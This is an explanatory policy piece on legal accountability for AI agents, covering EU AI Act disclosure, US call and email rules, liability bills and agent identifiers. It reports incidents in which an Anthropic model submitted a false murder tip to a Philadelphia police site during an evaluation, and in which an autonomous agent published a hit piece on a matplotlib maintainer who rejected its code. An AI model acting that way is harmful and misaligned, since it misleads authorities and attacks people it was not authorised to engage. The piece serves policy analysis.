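### The European Union's rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. There are exceptions for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person and for some law enforcement systems. The duty applies whether the person is a consumer or a receptionist. A provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3%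 of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50 puts this duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. For Gemini, that is Google. For a home-made agent, it could be whoever published the scaffold or the person who connected it to a model and a phone line. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other requirements, but not from Article 50.

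### One booking and one cold email

Suppose one agent phones a restaurant to book a table for four on Friday, and another, like Quinn in the Bottleneck Labs trial, emails a programmer a free report on his code and offers a longer one for $49.

| | Booking call | Cold email |
|---|---|---|
| Consent in the US | None for a landline, but required for a mobile | None |
| Details required in the US | Who is responsible, and a phone number | Accurate sender details, a postal address, a way to opt out and a notice that it is an advertisement |
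| Must it disclose AI in the US? | Not under the FCC's rules | Not under CAN-SPAM |
| Must it disclose AI in the EU? | Yes, unless obvious | Probably, unless obvious |
| Who answers first in the US? | The user who asked for the booking | The business selling the report |

If the restaurant uses a mobile number, the agent probably still has consent to call. The FCC has long taken the view that people who give out their number invite calls on it, so a restaurant that advertises a number for bookings is inviting booking calls. An agent that calls the same number to sell the owner a new oven would need written consent.

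The email would need the recipient's consent in much of Europe. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for marketing email to individuals who are not existing customers, while member states set their own rules for email to companies. In the US, recipients have to opt out of each sender separately, which helps little if many different agents each send one email.

CAN-SPAM would not have applied to the thank-you email Pike received, because the email advertised nothing. The signature disclosed that an AI had written the email, but a recipient who wants to complain needs to know who runs the agent, and the model's name doesn't identify that person or organization.

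### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about open cases. The model submitted a form saying it might have information about a murder, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.

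The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The delay therefore did not harm the investigation, but a more convincing tip could have wasted a detective's time for weeks before anyone explained where it came from.

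Anthropic was the developer, the operator and the user, so it was clearly responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the case as one of several in which Claude had acted on real websites in unintended ways, with minimal real-world impact. The company notified each government agency involved and said it was changing its training.

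The rules on calls, advertising and bots would have helped the police little, because the model filled in a web form, sold nothing and dealt with a public body. Laws against false reports generally apply to people who know that a report is false, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. The main failure was that a company could run an agent on live websites without promptly noticing what it submitted.

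### An attack by an agent with an unknown owner

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project required human contributors. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. Willison (2026) concluded that the agent was running on OpenClaw and had acted fairly autonomously.

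Shambaugh learned of the attack almost immediately, but he didn't know whose agent had written it. According to a later post on his blog, someone came forward anonymously as its operator. This person described the agent as a social experiment and denied telling it to attack him, but had left it running for six days after the attack. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so none of them could have seen everything the agent did.

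The operator's denial is hard to check. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called the author an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that people had passed off their own Moltbook posts as the work of AI. If the operator wrote or requested the attack, it was ordinary anonymous abuse, and if the agent wrote it on its own, the operator was at least careless. Shambaugh had nobody to hold to account in either case.

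The same dispute produced a second false publication, with a very different outcome. Shambaugh pointed out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the technology site Ars Technica had attributed fabricated quotations to him in its coverage of the story. The site admitted that AI had made them up and withdrew the article. Both texts contained AI-generated material about a real person, but Ars Technica had a known publisher with a reputation to protect.

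Professions with membership rules might handle such a case better. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that actuaries would quickly identify and discipline the people behind agents that interfered with their exams or magazine, though it adds, "wouldn't they?" Open-source projects usually accept contributions from anyone with an account, so they have much less power over a contributor they have never met.

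### Luna's staff

Andon Labs is clearly the legal employer of the people who work in Luna's shop in San Francisco. Luna chose them and gives them instructions, but the company owes them their wages and must follow employment law. If Luna rejected applicants because of their age or race, Andon Labs could not defend itself by blaming the software. California's employment discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep the related records for four years.

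The company can still be slow to deal with a problem. One worker arrived late 17 times before Luna recommended dismissal. But people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, so the worker could raise objections with a person.

Applicants who didn't know that Luna was an AI were in a weaker position, because someone who thinks a human manager rejected them has no reason to ask how a machine made the decision. A clear legal employer is useful here only to people who know that something may have gone wrong.

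### Making developers pay

A draft US law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. In the announcement of the outline, Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

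There is a good case for holding the developer responsible. The developer can change how the model behaves everywhere, has money to pay damages and is usually easier to find than an anonymous owner. A programmer who receives an invoice for work he never ordered has no contract with anyone involved and cannot inspect the agent's log.

A developer cannot prevent everything its customers do. An owner might instruct an agent to attack anyone who rejects its code, then claim that the attack was a surprise. A court would have to decide whose intentions matter, and it would need the owner's files to tell whether the owner requested the attack. If the agent had switched between models, the victim would also have to show which one wrote the attack. Developers might respond by making their models refuse to contact strangers, which would stop some useful calls too.

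A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would share the cost more widely. A court could hold developers, distributors and deployers "jointly and severally liable", which means that a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. The companies would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Suppose an agent causes $10,000 of damage, and a court finds the developer 30% responsible and the operator 70%. The victim could collect the full $10,000 from the developer, which would have to recover $7,000 from the operator. If the operator had vanished, the developer would bear that loss instead of the victim.

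Responsibility under such laws will depend heavily on their definitions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a summary of another US bill, defines developers to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product, even for their own use. An OpenClaw user who rewrites an agent's personality and instructions might qualify, although it is unclear whether editing a text file is a substantial modification.

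Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October on another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. None of these bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about topics including the gap this left. A revised Product Liability Directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not compensate a restaurant for a table that an agent booked by mistake.

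Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for small harms, since nobody will sue over 30 seconds spent reading an email. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with a market-based approach and one that aims to get relief to victims quickly, and favours combining all three.

### Identifiers for agents

An identifier would let a recipient trace an agent to somebody who can answer for it. One possible system would work as follows:

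1. The operator registers the agent with a phone company, email provider or independent registry, which checks the operator's identity.
2. The agent receives a secret digital key and uses it to sign each message.
3. The recipient's software checks the signature against a public key. A forger without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature.
4. If the recipient complains, the registry forwards the complaint to the operator and can suspend the identifier.

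The registry could withhold the operator's name from the recipient and reveal it only to a court. The registry would have given Shambaugh somewhere to complain while the agent was still running. It would also let an email provider limit the total messages from one operator, even one running 400 agents.

Parts of such a system already exist. US phone companies sign many calls to vouch that the caller may use the number, and some AI companies sign the requests their agents send to websites. But the owner of a home-made agent can leave the signature out. Identifiers would work only if enough services distrusted unsigned messages, which would also make life harder for people with honest reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers.

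Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents that Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default. Only seven had published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them. The survey relied largely on public documents, so some of the 21 may have disclosed in practice.

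Gemini's and Grok Bot's calling features, both released since then, do better. If a restaurant has a question about a booking Gemini made, it can also call back and reach the person who asked for the booking.
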